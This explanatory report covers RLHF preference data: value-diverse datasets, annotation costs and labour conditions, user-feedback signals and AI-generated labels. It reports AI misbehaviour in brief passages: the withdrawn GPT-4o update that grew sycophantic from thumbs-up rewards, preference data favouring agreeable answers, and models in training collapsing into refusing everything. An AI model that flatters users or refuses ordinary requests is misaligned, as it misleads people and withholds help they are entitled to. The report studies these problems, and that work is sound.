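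In this experiment, GPT-4o made the choices in place of human annotators, playing someone who cares about only one value. Real annotators also care about accuracy, length and tone, so the win rates don't show how well a model would learn from people. GPT-4o also graded the results, so a high win rate means that the model learned GPT-4o's idea of, say, traditional values. In a check on 120 pairs, GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' labels 86% of the time for the first dimension and 78% for the second.

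Using an AI judge weakens the comparison between the three sets of answers much less, because the same judge rated all of them. A judge that consistently applies one preference makes that preference as easy to learn as possible, yet the models still learned little when the answers shared one outlook. Human annotators are noisier and would probably have taught them even less. The one uneven condition was in GRPO, one of the training methods, where the researchers often penalized drift from the original model more heavily on the two older sets of answers, because the models otherwise collapsed into refusing everything. But the gap was just as large with DPO, where they did not vary the penalty between the sets.

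### The dataset and its balanced part

Community Alignment contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators, a separate group from the YouGov survey respondents. Each comparison is a choice among four answers, and 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. In the first turn of a conversation, three answers came from the new method and the fourth was Llama's ordinary reply. In later turns, all four came from the new method. Annotators were told to follow their own opinions and ignore what the company might value. They explained 44% of their choices in writing.

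To catch careless annotators, the researchers used test questions with only one relevant answer. A prompt might ask for a school science essay, and three of the four answers would be a recipe, a joke and advice on booking a cruise.

For a cross-section of the five countries, a smaller group of 2,215 annotators is a better starting point. The researchers selected them so that the group's proportions by age, sex and ethnicity came within five percentage points of their targets, or within ten for people over 55 in France and Italy. The age and sex targets were for users of generative AI in each country, not all adults.

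| | All annotators | Balanced subset |
|---|---|---|
| India | 1,192 | 775 |
| Brazil | 703 | 575 |
| United States | 672 | 350 |
| Italy | 531 | 290 |
| France | 505 | 225 |
| Men, among Indians | 69% | 54% |
| 55 or older, among Americans | 12% | 18% |
| Graduates, among Americans | 77% | 77% |
| Right-leaning, among Americans | 17% | 15% |
| Left-leaning, among Americans | 33% | 34% |

The selection corrected the surplus of Indian men but did not adjust for education or politics. Even in the balanced part, left-leaning Americans outnumber right-leaning ones by more than two to one, which matters for a dataset designed to capture traditional values. All annotators, including those who judged answers in Hindi or Portuguese, needed some English to read the instructions. Many people over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call.

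At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts in Community Alignment. MultiPref already had four judgements per pair, although Zhang and colleagues call Community Alignment the first preference dataset in which annotators overlap on prompts. Ten people can reveal a disagreement but are too few to measure it well. A view that 10% of the population holds would be missing from a random group of ten about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰).

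The shared prompts also avoid the most contested subjects. A model wrote the prompts, and the researchers told it to leave out politics, human rights, and physical, mental and emotional health, so the message about a loss might have been excluded. Annotators could raise such subjects in their own prompts, but only one person judged the answers to each of those prompts.

### What the new answers hide

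The researchers admit that two dimensions are few. They argue that two are enough for their negative result, because a method that can't capture two of the broadest differences in values is unlikely to capture finer ones. They concede that having only two weakens their positive result, that the new method helps. *EVALUESTEER* (2025), a test of reward models that uses the same dimensions, defends them because they explain 70–75% of the variation in values between cultures. That defence is little help here, since the survey found hardly any variation between countries on everyday prompts.

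Movva and colleagues trained a small neural network to find 32 recurring ways in which paired answers differ, rather than choosing the dimensions in advance. They had a language model describe each difference, then estimated its effect on annotators' choices with answer length held constant. In Community Alignment, the preference that varied most from person to person was about formatting, not values. Most annotators strongly preferred bulleted lists to paragraphs, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs.

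They also found that each way of producing answers hides some preferences. PRISM's answers to a question about abortion or religion differ mainly in tone and in whether the model engages at all. Community Alignment's answers share a fairly consistent style but differ in content, for example in whether they recommend luxury or budget options. PRISM can therefore show whether people mind a refusal but little about which values they want in an answer. Community Alignment is better suited to studying those values than reactions to refusals.

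Another objection is that answers written to be different may be unnatural. In the procrastination example, one of Llama's replies opened with a statement that it came from someone who values productivity. The instruction for the final dataset forbids such openings, but the value expressed can still be irrelevant to the prompt. Movva and colleagues found that answers stressing sustainability won 34 percentage points less often than others. In the examples they read, sustainability had nothing to do with the request. Hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain the gap, since about three-quarters of the annotators who placed themselves on a political scale chose the centre or left. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to score answers lower for mentioning sustainability, even when the user has asked about it.

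### Less taste for flattery?

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), also from Meta, used the dataset to study sycophancy. The researchers had an AI grader score how much each answer agreed with the user, then counted how often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one. The last column below excludes ties.

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Share choosing the more agreeable when answers differed |
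|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's early data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The gap between the second and fourth columns is 10.6 points for Anthropic's data, 8.6 for Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 for Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the instructions and the choice of annotators may explain part of the contrast. The options explain another part, because 70% of the pairs in Community Alignment were equally agreeable and so could not show a preference for or against agreeableness. The contrast remains when these ties are removed, and it is largest where agreement does most harm, when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader judged to be wrong. In those cases, Chatbot Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community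 Alignment's annotators favoured the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Movva and colleagues found that those annotators had a 12-point preference for answers that framed things optimistically and left out criticism, so they were not stern judges in general.

### Learning a preference and serving it

In the training experiment, the researchers trained models to express survival values, which include an ethnocentric outlook and low tolerance. They don't recommend deploying such models, and say that being able to learn a preference is only a step towards deciding what to do with it. Movva and colleagues would limit personalisation to low-risk features. They adjusted only for each annotator's taste for lists or paragraphs, learned from up to 16 conversations. This improved predictions of that person's other choices by about one point on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect prediction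 scores 100. Adjusting for political views might improve predictions more, but it could also leave people hearing only what they already believe.

A developer who wants to reflect differences in values still has to choose how. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, distinguish three goals that people often confuse. In reply to the message about a loss, a model built to cover the range of views would offer both religious and secular comfort in one answer. A model built to adapt to a stated perspective would wait for some sign of the user's beliefs. A model built to match a population would give the religious reply as often as that population prefers it.

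Data from negatively correlated sampling can help with all three, but variety alone achieves none of them, because a model can produce four different outlooks that few people hold. A model can also match a population's overall preferences while serving the people in it badly. Suppose half the users are religious and want the religious reply 80% of the time, and the other half want it 20% of the time. A model that swapped the two groups' preferences would still give the religious reply half the time overall, matching the population's overall preference.

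## What preference data costs

More annotators, specialists, balanced samples and repeated questions all cost money, and developers rarely publish how much they spend. Lambert, who has bought preference data, calls its collection one of the most opaque parts of RLHF. A chapter of Lambert's online book on RLHF describes how a purchase usually goes and puts a smaller contract at about $500,000.

### From contract to delivery

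A buyer first needs a vendor, a company that recruits annotators and manages their work. Good annotators are scarce, so vendors favour buyers with large budgets or famous names, and new buyers may have to wait. Some vendors discount the first batches to win a buyer's business. Others have delivered what they promised only after the buyer threatened legal action. Default contracts often forbid buyers to publish what they make with the data, which may help explain why so few human preference datasets are public.

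The buyer and vendor then agree on instructions, usually a long document covering priorities and difficult cases. Buyers have to book work on mathematics or code weeks ahead. A buyer who realises the data would be more useful a month later can't always postpone, because the vendor has already assigned its annotators.

The data typically arrives over six weeks, in weekly batches that grow over time. The buyer and vendor use the first batches to settle what they want, and Lambert expects the buyer to discard more of the data from these batches than from later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model.

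The cost of each usable comparison can depend heavily on whether the buyer is ready for the data. Suppose a buyer pays $500,000 for 40,000 comparisons, or $12.50 each, delivered in weekly batches of 2,000, 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 10,000. If the buyer discards the first batch and half of the second, the remaining 36,000 cost $13.89 each. If the buyer's training system isn't working until the fifth week, and the earlier comparisons are out of date by then, the 20,000 usable ones cost $25 each.

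Lambert describes a similar experience at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*. The team was buying human preference data for the first time, also over six weeks, and saw no meaningful gains on its tests. It still had to use up the contract, so annotators spent the last weeks judging answers from models the team had little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that was never used in a final model.

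### Why comparisons go stale

Preference comparisons become less useful as the language model changes. Suppose an early version often answers only half of the question. Annotators pick whichever answer covers everything, and the reward model learns to score complete answers higher. After a round of training, nearly all the answers are complete, so annotators choose between them on accuracy or tone. The reward model was trained on few such choices but still scores the answers, and further training pushes the language model towards whatever the reward model overrates.

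Developers want on-policy data, meaning comparisons of answers from the model they are training or a close relative of it, and they have to decide how often to buy more. Casper and colleagues point out that buying too often wastes information in the old comparisons, but if developers wait too long, the model starts producing answers that the reward model scores unreliably. Some errors also become hard to correct. If the reward model underrates a trait, the trait disappears from the model's answers, so annotators never get to choose answers that have it.

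Meta's Llama 2 is the best-documented example. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches and used them to train five successive versions of its chatbot (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *Llama 2*). Annotators wrote a prompt, saw answers from two variants of the model, and marked which was better and by how much.

| Batch | Comparisons | Average turns | Average tokens in a conversation with one answer |
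|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 3.9 | 662 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 |

The first seven batches supplied only a fifth of the comparisons. Touvron and colleagues attribute the larger size of later batches to new recruits and to annotators getting faster with practice.

The later comparisons took more reading and were harder to decide. As the chatbot improved, annotators rated a sharply higher share of pairs as nearly equal. Close pairs are also harder for a reward model. Meta's helpfulness model predicted the annotators' choice on 80.7% of pairs where they found one answer significantly better, but on only 54.7% of near-ties. So a developer pays for more reading per comparison and learns less from many of them.

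Old data still has some value. Meta mixed in comparisons of other models' answers from public datasets, and Touvron and colleagues saw no harm from them. Lambert also concedes that the need for on-policy data is not well documented. The Llama 2 results suggest that a developer can start with older comparisons and save its own budget for the current model.

### A formula for the bill

The cost of one usable comparison is roughly

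cost = (hourly pay × hours per judgement × annotators per item × vendor's mark-up) / share kept

A realistic range for pay is $28 to $90 an hour. Zhang and colleagues report that the vendor for Community Alignment set rates in this range, depending on the annotator's country and education. The other values here are assumptions: five minutes per judgement, three annotators per item, no mark-up, and 80% of items kept.

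- At $28 an hour: 28 × (5/60) × 3 / 0.8 = $8.75
- At $90 an hour: 90 × (5/60) × 3 / 0.8 = $28.13

A dataset of 100,000 comparisons would then cost about $0.9 million to $2.8 million. Five minutes per comparison is plausible for a chatbot. In Llama 2's last batch, the conversation and both answers came to about 1,270 tokens, or about 940 words, which take nearly four minutes to read in full. Using three annotators per comparison is a choice, and in Community Alignment itself, only one person judged the answers to each prompt that an annotator wrote.

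Vendors can charge substantially more than they pay annotators. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) relays a report by The Information on the finances of Mercor, a vendor whose customers include OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, so it charges about 1.5 times what it pays them. If the $28 to $90 is what annotators received and their vendor applied the same mark-up, the range becomes $13.13 to $42.19 per comparison. Mercor expects its gross margin to rise from 33% to 56% by 2030. If contractors' pay still makes up nearly all its direct costs by then, it will charge about 2.3 times what it pays them.

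The formula also leaves out the cost of training and screening annotators. Everyone who worked on Community Alignment first completed ten training conversations. The median annotator completed 26 conversations, so if that count excludes training, the training added 38% to their work. Each group of up to 500 annotators could start the real task only after it passed 85% of its attention tests and auditors rated at least 85% of its written reasons as medium or high quality. The project later removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed checks. A diverse sample usually requires many annotators who each do a little work, so the developer has to pay to train and screen more people.

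### Twenty-three pence a rating

PRISM was far cheaper. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, so paying 1,500 people cost about 1,500 × £9 × 70/60 = £15,750, or about 23 pence for each of the 68,371 ratings. This leaves out Prolific's fee, the cost of running 21 models and the researchers' own time.

The $8.75 comparison costs about 30 times as much, taking a pound as $1.25. The higher wage explains only a small part of that:

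| | PRISM | Example at $28 an hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $11.25 | $28 | 2.5 |
| Minutes per judgement | 1.5 | 5 | 3.3 |
| People per item | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Share kept | 100% | 80% | 1.25 |

The 1.5 minutes per rating is the length of the whole session, including the opening survey, divided by the number of ratings. A comparison requires two PRISM ratings, but four ratings of answers to the same prompt yield six pairs, so the time per pair can be lower than 1.5 minutes.

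PRISM was cheap because it collected ordinary people's own opinions, which nobody had to verify. A second annotator would have added another opinion rather than checked the first. A developer can buy a lot of data on what people like for £15,750, but finding out which of two legal arguments is sound costs much more.

### The market for experts

Vendors now compete for professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports advertised rates that Bloomberg collected in October. The last column of the table below applies the cost formula to a comparison that takes an hour, with three experts, a mark-up of 1.5 and 80% of the data kept. An hour is realistic for professional work, since the experts in OpenAI's *GDPval* took longer.

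| Expert | Advertised hourly pay | Cost of one comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | $2,250 |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | $956 |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | $675 |

At the attorney's rate, 100,000 comparisons would cost $225 million, so developers can afford such experts only for small, carefully chosen sets of questions. Even so, expert work is spreading. PYMNTS also reports that experts make up 30% of participants on Prolific, the site where PRISM found its volunteers.

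Advertised rates are a poor guide to what people take home. About 30,000 professionals work through Mercor each week, according to 凤凰网's 2026 feature *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is to teach AI to replace them"). Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 was $614 million. If two-thirds of that went to 30,000 people a week for 26 weeks, they received an average of about $525 a week each. That equals about 12 hours' work at $45 an hour, or little more than one hour at $400.

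The vendors have grown very large. Reuters reported that Surge AI took in more than $1 billion in 2024 and Scale AI $870 million. *AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Mercor claims $2 billion in annual recurring revenue, despite a security breach in March. That figure is June's revenue of about $167 million multiplied by 12, but monthly revenue averaged only $102 million in the first half of the year. *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) announced in November that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion.

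Vendors sell several kinds of work, so these revenues don't measure spending on comparisons. In one Mercor project in the Chinese feature, hundreds of people wrote questions, ideal answers and detailed criteria for judging an answer. In another, they rated chatbot conversations against set criteria. Developers want such criteria because they let a model practise on professional work much as it practises on code that either runs or fails. Mercor has also bought Deeptune, which builds simulated software environments where a model can learn by attempting tasks, with less need for human judgments.

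Developers still buy comparisons. *Llama 2* recommended moving effort from written answers to preferences because the model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. By the time of Llama 3.1, according to Interconnects, one of Meta's post-training leads would have spent the entire data budget on preferences and RLHF. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes Anthropic's documentation for Claude 3, which lists choosing preferred outputs among its data workers' tasks, and finds a similar statement for Claude 4. These sources don't show what share of data spending goes to comparisons in 2026. Mercor's figures don't either, because they divide its revenue by type of customer (about 91% came from companies that build foundation models), not by type of work.

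### Low pay and distressing work

In January 2023 Billy Perrigo reported in *TIME* that workers in Kenya had taken home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text for OpenAI. Much of the text described sexual abuse, violence or self-harm, and some workers said it had left them with lasting distress. OpenAI paid their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, a contract rate of $12.50 an hour, which is six to nine times the workers' take-home pay, compared with Mercor's mark-up of about 1.5 times. Sama replied that the $12.50 also covered costs such as facilities, benefits and management, and that workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax.

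The workers in this case were labelling harmful passages to train a filter, not comparing answers, though people often cite it as an example of how RLHF harms annotators. Annotators who make safety comparisons see similar material. In Llama 2's safety data, both answers were unsafe in 35% of pairs, so the annotator had to choose the less harmful one.

Pay rates like those in Kenya still exist. *GENDIS* (2026), an academic dataset of YouTube comments about gender, paid annotators about $4.40 a day in India, $8.60 in Nigeria and $10.47 to $13.92 in Kenya. Assuming an eight-hour day, the Kenyan rate is $1.31 to $1.74 an hour. *GENDIS* reports these figures because it treats pay as part of a dataset's documentation, a standard few commercial developers meet. At the high end of academic pay, *CommunityBench* (2026) paid three annotators about $15 an hour each to compare answers. If each judgment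 takes five minutes and 80% are kept, as assumed earlier, a comparison judged by all three costs $4.69.

Better-paid annotators have different complaints, mostly about job insecurity. The Chinese feature follows Katya, a writer who lost her content-marketing work to AI. An advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more led her to Mercor's website, but it looked so suspicious that she closed it. Some weeks later, still unemployed, she applied when a message invited her to. She had to install monitoring software, and nobody told her whose model she was training. Two days after she started, the project stopped without warning, and Mercor later cancelled it. When another offer arrived on a Sunday evening, with a briefing 45 minutes after signing, she accepted and worked until she could no longer stay awake. Like most of the workers interviewed, she asked for a false name because she feared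 retaliation.

Katya's story shows how insecurity could affect the data, although one person's story can't show how common this is. She spent that night rating whether a chatbot's tone was appropriate and whether it had followed instructions. A developer who sees only the finished ratings can't tell which ones came from an exhausted annotator.

In January 2025 contractors sued Scale AI, alleging that work on violent and abusive prompts had harmed them psychologically and that the company had given them too little support. Scale said that it warned people about such material, let them opt out and offered wellness programmes. The price of safety data should include the cost of these protections. The formula has no separate term for them, so a vendor that omits them looks cheaper.

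### Free feedback from users

A developer with a popular product can get judgements for free. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers and asks which is better, and many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Midjourney, an image generator, offers several pictures and trains on the one the user selects. This data is on-policy because users are judging the current product, and it covers the questions they actually ask.

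Casper and colleagues also warned that feedback from users could be biased or poisoned. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is less informative than a comparison because the user sees no alternative, and only some users click. Perhaps the biggest difficulty is that the answer may flatter the person judging it. Lambert mentions a question inspired by John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, about whether someone other than the author of a prompt should judge the answers, to avoid sycophancy. Paid annotators could work that way for single answers, but in a long conversation the author has to react before the next turn can begin.

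OpenAI ran into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. It released the update on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believed that user feedback can favour agreeable answers, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

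A small calculation shows how adding a useful signal can do this. Suppose the main reward model scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, while the users' signal scores the flattering one 0.8 higher. If users' feedback makes up 30% of the total reward, the honest answer still leads by 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.11. At 50%, it trails by 0.15. Both signals are the same as before, and only the weights have changed. (These numbers are invented. OpenAI did not publish its weights.)

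The case is good evidence that user feedback is risky, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI thought that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem. PRISM-X later found that paid participants also tended to reward flattery, though less strongly.

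OpenAI's checks missed the update's sycophancy. The update did well in offline tests and in trials with a small number of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive results. The trials were very unlikely to catch the fault because users' approval was also part of the reward. Casper and colleagues had already made the general point that when human approval is both the training signal and the test, the two tend to fail together.

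Users' clicks are more useful for finding problems than for deciding how to fix them. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so a developer can collect the conversations that users disliked and pay annotators to judge what the model should have said. This lowers the cost of finding informative examples without letting the clicks determine what the model learns to value. It won't find flattery that users enjoyed, so the developer needs a separate test for that.

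### Is the trade-off fundamental?

Many of the developers discussed so far could have had better data for almost no extra money. Asking a model for four different answers in one reply takes no extra annotator time, and neither does recording who made each judgement. Asking annotators how strongly they preferred an answer added only 6–10% to their time. Casper and colleagues call the trade-off between cost and quality fundamental because good, varied examples always take more effort, but that applies to developers who already spend money well.

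Spending more doesn't guarantee better data. Hugging Face paid for six weeks of comparisons and got little from them. Touvron and colleagues improved Llama 2 by replacing millions of outside examples of good answers with 27,540 carefully made ones, and found that vendors differed markedly in how much their data helped. More comparisons did continue to help Meta's reward models, which were still improving after more than a million.

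The trade-off is hardest to avoid once a model is good. The number of judgements needed to distinguish a preference from chance grows roughly with 1/(share − 0.5)², where the share is the proportion of people who choose the better answer. If that share falls from 80% to 55%, a developer needs (0.30/0.05)² = 36 times as many judgements. When the worse answer has a serious error that is hard to spot, the developer also needs experts, who cost hundreds or thousands of dollars per comparison.

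Casper and colleagues also predicted that cost would keep long conversations out of the data. For Llama 2, Meta had a large budget and deliberately collected more conversations with several turns. The text per example nearly doubled, but the average number of turns was 4.4 in the first batch and 4.3 in the last. This offers some support for the prediction, although we can't tell from the averages whether cost was the reason.

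The largest developers can afford ordinary comparisons, but for smaller ones the cost determines whether they collect human preferences at all. Lambert notes that human data can look cheap beside the cost of computing, and $2.8 million for 100,000 comparisons is small next to Mercor's revenue from its customers. Most university groups have nowhere near that much to spend, and many use AI feedback or ready-made reward models instead.

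Even so, a larger budget, better planning and a more careful choice of examples all ease the trade-off within RLHF, so it is not fundamental in the sense Casper and colleagues intended.

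## AI labels in place of human ones

A language model can compare two answers in seconds for a few cents, so developers who can't afford enough human comparisons often use AI feedback instead. They can also have a model label every pair and pay people to judge only the ones it probably got wrong, if they have a way to identify those pairs.

### From written principles to AI labels

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, is an influential early method. As Liu and colleagues describe it in their survey, a model first writes answers, criticises them against a list of written principles and revises them, and the developer trains the model on the revisions. The model then writes pairs of answers, and an AI judge picks the better one in each pair. Anthropic trained the reward model on a mixture of human and AI preferences. UltraFeedback, a later public dataset, is a large collection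 of AI feedback.

At Google, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, compared the two sources of labels directly. They trained small versions of Google's PaLM 2 model on existing human comparisons, and again on the same pairs labelled by the largest PaLM 2. The researchers read off the probabilities that the AI judge gave to "1" and "2". For summaries and helpful dialogue, but not for harmlessness, they had it write out its reasoning first. People evaluated the results:

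| Result | Trained on human labels | Trained on AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful answers preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% |
| Answers rated harmless (64% for the starting model) | 76% | 88% |

Only the difference in harmlessness was statistically significant. Yet on all three tasks, the reward models trained on AI labels predicted people's choices less accurately than those trained on human labels (e.g. 67.8% against 76.0% for helpful dialogue). A developer who judged the AI labels only by this accuracy would have underrated them.

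Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The AI figure is GPT-4's 2023 price for 830 tokens of input and 61 of reasoning, doubled because they asked about each pair in both orders. The human figure is Google Cloud's rate for one person to read 304 words. The gap is wider for chatbot answers. The $8.75 estimated earlier for three people to judge a comparison would buy about 146 of these AI labels, or somewhat fewer if the answers were longer.

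AI judges can also avoid the problem of stale comparisons. In another experiment, a PaLM 2 model scored each new answer from 1 to 10 during training, so there was no reward model to go out of date. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time, or 56% after adjusting for length, over summaries from a model trained with a reward model that had learned from the same judge's labels.

### How often people and AI judges agree

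Casper and colleagues collected three early studies in which people and AI systems disagreed up to 10%, 46% and 22% of the time. The tasks differed, so a developer can't assume that the rate for one applies to another.

The 22% comes from the summaries in Lee and colleagues' study, where the judge matched the human choice 78% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with each other on such pairs (73–77%). But Lee and colleagues tested the judge only on pairs where the annotator had been highly confident, which are presumably easier. They did not apply this filter to the dialogue tasks, where the best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness.

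Casper and colleagues object that AI feedback can't be a complete solution to alignment, because someone must first align the model that gives it. They add that AI judges can share failures that people don't have, such as a weakness to inputs designed to fool them. The first objection is less serious for a narrow task, where the developer can check the judge against a sample of trusted human labels before relying on it. It is most serious when people can't evaluate the answers themselves, because there are then no trusted labels.

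### Position, length and style

*A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026) lists three biases that researchers had found in AI judges by 2023: a preference for the answer shown first, longer answers, and answers from models similar to the judge.

Position bias is the easiest to measure. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest did so in 56%. In these cases, the largest nearly always favoured the first position, while the smaller ones favoured the second. Averaging the results from both orders removes the bias, but if a model's choice depends only on position, the result is a tie. For example, a model that gives 70% to whichever summary comes first gives each summary an average of 50%.

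In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o rank sets of four conversations presented in random order. It ranked the first conversation highest 33.8% of the time and the last 15.0% of the time. People ranked the first highest 24.1% of the time and the last 28.6%.

GPT-4o favored longer responses about as much as people did. For both, each extra 100 characters multiplied the odds of a top ranking by about 1.15. They also rewarded flattery to a similar degree. Replacing the human labels with AI ones would therefore have left these two biases at about the same level.

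A judge model's preference for its own style is harder to establish, because the answers it favours from its own model family may actually be better. Human verdicts on the same pairs would help to distinguish bias from a real difference in quality.

### Sending doubtful pairs to people

Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, tested a way to divide the labelling between a model and people. (A different Xu led *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*.) Their method has four steps:

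1. GPT-4o labels every pair, following a description of the task, some principles and a few examples.
2. The developer trains a reward model on these labels and calculates how much higher it scores GPT-4o's choice than the rejected answer in each pair.
3. A large gap means that the label fits the general pattern and is probably right, while a small or negative gap marks a doubtful label. People judge pairs from the doubtful end. In the most extreme cases, the developer reverses the label without asking anyone.
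4. The developer trains a new reward model on the human labels, each repeated several times, and on the AI labels that look safe, then goes back to step 2.

After about five rounds, the last reward model labels the whole dataset. Xu and colleagues tried this on Anthropic's early dialogue data and on summaries of Reddit posts. They then trained chatbots with DPO and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare the answers with those of the model before preference training:

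| Source of labels | Win rate, dialogue | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, plus people on a selected 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The model trained on the selected labels also beat one trained on a fully human dataset, which Xu and colleagues attribute to removing noisy human labels. Similar preferences between AI systems probably don't explain the ranking, since Claude rated the model trained only on GPT-4o's labels lowest.

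People labelled pairs only from a quarter of the dataset, so the 6% figure amounts to 24% of that quarter, close to the share that GPT-4o got wrong (25.3%). The reward model then labelled the other three quarters. Part of the saving therefore comes from using less data, which a developer could do without any AI labels. A reward model trained on a quarter of the data labelled entirely by people would show how much the selection itself contributes, but the comparisons don't include one.

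The benefit of the human labels depended heavily on how Xu and colleagues combined them with the AI labels. When they gave the human labels extra weight and left out doubtful AI labels, five rounds raised the reward model's accuracy on the dialogue data from 75.0% to 87.7%. When they did neither, the same amount of human labelling raised it to only 75.8%, about the same as using no human labels (75.7%). Leaving out doubtful AI labels without the extra weight also helped, though less in the early rounds. Lee and colleagues pooled full sets of human and AI labels for summaries and found no improvement over human labels alone.

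These accuracy figures are surprisingly high. Lee and colleagues' reward models, trained entirely on human labels, predicted people's choices in Anthropic's data only 72–76% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its annotators on about 63% of the examples they checked. Xu and colleagues eventually reached 91.8%. They probably tested on cleaner or more predictable labels than the originals.

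The human labels also came from the existing datasets, so nobody judged the doubtful pairs afresh. People would probably take longer to judge such pairs and disagree about them more often. At the earlier prices, AI labels for 100,000 comparisons would cost $6,000 and human labels for 6% of them $52,500, a total of $58,500. Human labels for all of them would cost $875,000. Even if the doubtful pairs took people three times as long, the total would be $163,500.

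A more serious weakness is that the method looks for labels that break the AI judge's own pattern. If GPT-4o consistently favoured long answers, the reward model would learn to favour them too. Those labels would then have large gaps, so people would never see them. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues have the user check a sample of the confident labels, less than 0.1% of the data. In a dataset of 100,000 pairs, that is fewer than 100 pairs, which is enough to notice that GPT-4o has misunderstood the task but too few to detect a moderate bias.

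### Subtracting the judge's bias

Xia and colleagues deal with such a bias by estimating it and subtracting it. People label a small sample of pairs, the AI judge labels the same sample, and the difference between the two shows how far the judge is off. In the version based on DPO, they correct the training loss:

corrected loss = loss on all AI-labelled pairs − (loss on the sample with AI labels − loss on the sample with human labels)

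The same idea works for a simple percentage. Suppose that people prefer the longer of two answers 55% of the time, while an AI judge picks it 70% of the time across 10,000 pairs. Adding 500 human labels to the AI labels only lowers the combined figure to 69%. But if the judge also labels those 500 pairs and picks the longer answer 15 percentage points more often than people do, subtracting 15 from 70 gives the correct figure of 55%.

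The correction may save fewer human labels than a developer would hope, because it relies on the small sample to measure the bias. It saves the most when the judge already agrees closely with people. If the judge matches people on 80% of individual pairs in this example, the corrected figure is about as precise as one from 660 human labels alone, so the 10,000 AI labels have added the equivalent of about 160 human ones. If the judge's bias were 3 points and it matched people on 95% of pairs, the corrected figure would be as precise as one from about 2,000 human labels.

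When the human sample also contains answers from another model, Xia and colleagues weight each pair by how much more likely the current model is than the other model to produce both answers. These weights can become extreme. If the current model gives each token of a 200-token answer 5% more probability than the other model does, the weight for that answer alone is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

In all tests on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, the corrected methods performed close to training on clean labels, although the tests used labels from models where human labels were unavailable. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct, so if annotators prefer flattery, the correction will preserve that preference.

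### Choosing the question and the annotator

Deciding which pairs deserve a label is a form of experimental design, a branch of statistics that predates language models. In machine learning it is called active learning. Liu and colleagues' survey gives the amount of information in a comparison under the Bradley-Terry model. If two answers differ in a single trait, it is

information = p × (1 − p) × (difference in the trait)²

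where p is the chance that the first answer wins. The product p × (1 − p) is 0.25 for an even contest and 0.0099 when one answer wins 99% of the time, so for the same difference the even contest is about 25 times as informative. But two nearly identical answers also make an even contest, and they teach almost nothing because the difference is close to zero. The best pairs differ a lot and are still hard to call, such as an accurate but rude answer against a polite but vague one.

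A developer also wants the questions to cover different traits. A common rule, D-optimal design, chooses the set of comparisons that maximises the determinant of the combined information matrix. With two separate traits, the determinant is the product of the information about each. Ten equally informative questions score 10 × 0 = 0 if all are about length, and 5 × 5 = 25 if five are about length and five about tone.

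The choice of annotator can be part of the same calculation. Liu, Shi and Sun (2024), in *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give each annotator a reliability β for each subject, so that someone can be reliable on law and unreliable on music:

P(better answer chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap in score))

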